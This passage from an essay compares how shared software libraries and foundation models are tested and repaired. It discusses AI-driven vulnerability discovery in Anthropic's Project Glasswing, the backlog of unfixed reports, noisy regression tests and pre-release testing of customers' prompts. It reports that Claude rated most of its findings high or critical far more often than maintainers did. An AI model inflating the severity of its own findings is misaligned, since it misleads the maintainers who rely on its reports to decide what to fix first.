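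OpenSSL had millions of users and very few people whose job was to read its code. Raymond's law holds only if people look, and most users of a shared component assume that somebody else has. AI systems have since found much older bugs. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes another that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One setting made users prove their identity, and a second, meant only to delay that check, switched it off.

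### One number for one flaw

Someone who finds a security hole usually keeps it private for up to 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch before disclosing the hole, so that users have time to install the patch, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The public catalogue of these flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each one a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. If two people report the same flaw, the maintainers can merge the reports under one number. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a library in billions of devices. One entry, CVE-2026-5194, could alert all the companies that had built wolfSSL into their products.

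Giving a flaw a CVE number doesn't fix it. Even a small patch like the one for Heartbleed protects an organisation only after that organisation installs it, and many are slow to do so. In the Java collection above, 71.6% of the dependencies were out of date.

### When finding outruns fixing

In 2026, AI made security holes much easier to find, but it did not make maintainers much quicker to deal with them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to let selected organisations search important software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and kept a public ledger of the results. The table shows the figures for 2 November reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

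| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since early September.

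Some of that criticism goes too far. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products. Even for open-source projects, Anthropic may miss a patch that the maintainers didn't announce. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that in September, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. But even if the November figure were also half the true number, the maintainers would have fixed fewer than a tenth of the flaws reported to them.

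Most of the delay comes from people having to reproduce each reported flaw, decide whether it matters, write a patch and check that the patch breaks nothing else. By May, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview were taking an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor vulnerabilities.

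The finder's judgement of severity can also mislead. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that way. Claude's ratings would therefore give a maintainer little help in deciding which flaws to fix first. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Vulnerabilities were fixed faster when the people looking for them also controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used a different Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the slower repairs in open-source software largely to its reliance on volunteers to handle reports.

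Deployers of a closed foundation model are in a weaker position because only the developer can change the weights. Thousands of deployers could report faults, with AI agents doing much of the searching, but the developer still has to investigate them. If it can investigate 40 reports a month and receives 100, the backlog grows by 60 a month. Doubling the testers' productivity would make the backlog grow faster without increasing repairs. A test that helps the developer confirm a fault and find its cause may be more useful than several new reports.

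### How a model differs from a library

Several things that make software testing work are missing or much weaker for a foundation model.

| | Shared library | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| What a dependent can inspect | Often the source code | The replies, or weights that nobody can read like code |
| The same input, sent twice | Usually gives the same result | May give a different result |
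| Usual repair | A change to a few lines | Retraining, a new instruction or a filter |
| Old versions | The user can usually keep a copy | The developer can switch them off, unless it published the weights |
| Evidence for a report | A short test | Prompts, templates and perhaps a patient's words |

Source code helps most after a test has failed. A programmer can trace the failure to a particular line and suggest a fix. The Rust team has a tool that searches past versions to find the change that introduced a fault. A model's developer could do something similar if it saved copies of the weights during training and ran the failing test on each. It might find, for example, that the medicine error first appeared after training on short summaries. A deployer with only the finished model can't run this search.

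A language model's replies vary, so a test can suggest a regression even when the model is no worse. Suppose a model passes a test 95% of the time. If a developer runs the test once on the old version and once on an equally good new one, there is a 4.75% chance that it will pass and then fail. With 100,000 such tests, about 4,750 would look like regressions. Software has unreliable tests too, and Debian's maintainers sometimes rerun one, but for a language model unreliable tests are normal, so the developer has to compare failure rates over many runs.

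Repairs to a model are also less precise than repairs to ordinary software. The patch for Heartbleed added a check on the message's length and left the rest of OpenSSL unchanged. Retraining a model to keep the word "stopped" may also change its other behavior, as the attempts to repair Whisper showed. A filter is easier to add but catches only the errors its author anticipated. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected faults in such models to be hard to repair, and warned that people who have downloaded the weights may never install a corrected version. Ordinary software libraries have the same problem, as the outdated Java packages show.

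Customers of a hosted model have less control over when they upgrade than users of a software library. Programmers often "pin" a library, staying with one version until they are ready to change. This protects them from surprises but can go on for years. The engineer who wrote about CRAN had once led a major change to the search program Elasticsearch, and more than six years later thousands of projects were still using an older version. Developers that sell access to a model often let customers pin a dated version too, but only until the developer retires it. Retirement prevents customers from staying with a faulty version forever, but it also means the scribe firm has to move by the developer's date, even though it has adjusted its templates to the old model's behaviour.

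In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied how updates to OpenAI's models affected prompts for recognising abusive comments. An update could make a prompt work less well or change which of several prompts worked best. They argue that ordinary regression testing, which checks that old tests still pass, needs rethinking for models. A single new error means little because the model may still have improved overall, so they recommend looking at groups of similar cases. Testers also have to allow for random variation and for small prompt changes that can have large effects.

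The last row of the table may be the easiest to address. The scribe firm can't send the developer a patient's consultation without permission, and may not want to reveal the template it spent months on. But it could invent a conversation in which a patient says she stopped taking warfarin in March, ask the model in plain words for a list of her current medicines, and count how often the list includes warfarin. If the error still occurs, the firm has a short test that contains nothing confidential and doesn't depend on its product.

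### What a Crater for a foundation model would need

To run its customers' tests before releasing each new model, a developer would first need the tests in a common form, as Rust has with its two commands. Each test would need a prompt, the settings and a way to mark the reply. A simple program could mark the warfarin test by searching the medicine list. Marking the general quality of a note would require a person or another language model, which may share the first model's mistakes.

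Next, the developer would choose whose tests to run. Nesbitt notes that package registries mostly record which other libraries depend on a library and miss the finished applications, where the strangest uses tend to be. A developer that sells access to its model has an advantage over the author of a free library because it knows which companies pay, though it may not know what they use the model for. Only 2 of Request's 83 usable dependents failed, so the developer should include many small firms along with its largest customers.

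The developer would then have to run each test repeatedly. With 1,000 customers, 100 tests each and 20 runs of every test on both the old and the new version, it would send four million requests, which would cost $200,000 at five cents each. Each customer's tests would produce 2,000 replies from each version. To keep false alarms to about one among the 1,000 customers, the developer could flag a customer only if chance alone would produce so large a difference in error rates once in 1,000 comparisons. It would then need about 1,300 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a customer's error rate had risen from 2% to 5%, so 2,000 should be enough. It would need more if errors tend to cluster on the same prompts.

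The failures would be harder to sort than Rust's. Crater's users can group thousands of broken crates by the compiler's error message, but a wrong medical note doesn't come with one. Staff, or a model they use, would have to work out which errors from different fields have the same cause.

Some of this already exists for foundation models. In 2023, OpenAI published a collection of tests called Evals and invited outsiders to add their own, offering early access to GPT-4 for good ones. Free tools such as Promptfoo let a deployer save its prompts and run them on several models. While the old and new versions of a model are both available, a deployer can compare them on its own cases. The methods that record a program's exchanges with a library, or generate a test for each use of it, could probably work for calls to a model too. But in most of these arrangements, the deployer starts testing only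 after the new model is released and has no dedicated way to send the results to the developer.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a developer that runs its own model already receives the scribe firm's prompts. The developer could also give customers early access to the new model so they can run the tests themselves. Customers would report only the number of passes and failures, and send an invented example if something broke. But developers worry about leaks, and this would let more people see an unreleased model.

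Customers might also worry that the developer would train the next model on their tests. The model would then pass them without necessarily getting better at the work. A customer could keep some tests back, run them only after release, and compare the scores with those on the tests it shared.

The incentives look better than for most outside testing. A deployer that reports a fault in the base model helps its rivals as much as itself. But if the scribe firm contributes tests of its own notes, the developer will check every new version for errors that would hurt the firm, which benefits the firm whatever its rivals do. The developer gets fewer complaints after release, and its customers move to the new model sooner. Nesbitt found it hard to see who would pay for such a service for ordinary free software libraries, but a large AI developer could easily afford one.

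The power to hold back a release may be the hardest part to copy. CRAN and Debian can hold back a new version because they control collections that authors want their packages in. A foundation model's developer controls its own release, so it could see the failures and release the new version anyway, as the Rust team did in 2024. A cloud company that offers many developers' models has some of Debian's power, since it could keep the old version as the default until its customers' tests passed, provided the developer still let it run that version.

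Such a scheme would also mainly find new faults. Crater counts a regression only when something that used to work stops working, and Debian's software ignores a test that has never passed. If the model has always listed stopped medicines as current, the warfarin test will fail on both versions, and a tool built like Crater will report no regression. A developer could easily keep the tests that fail on both versions, sort them by cause and see how many customers in different trades have the same problem. A hundred such failures from hospitals, law firms and banks would be good evidence of a fault in the base model, and the developer could use the same tests to check a repair.
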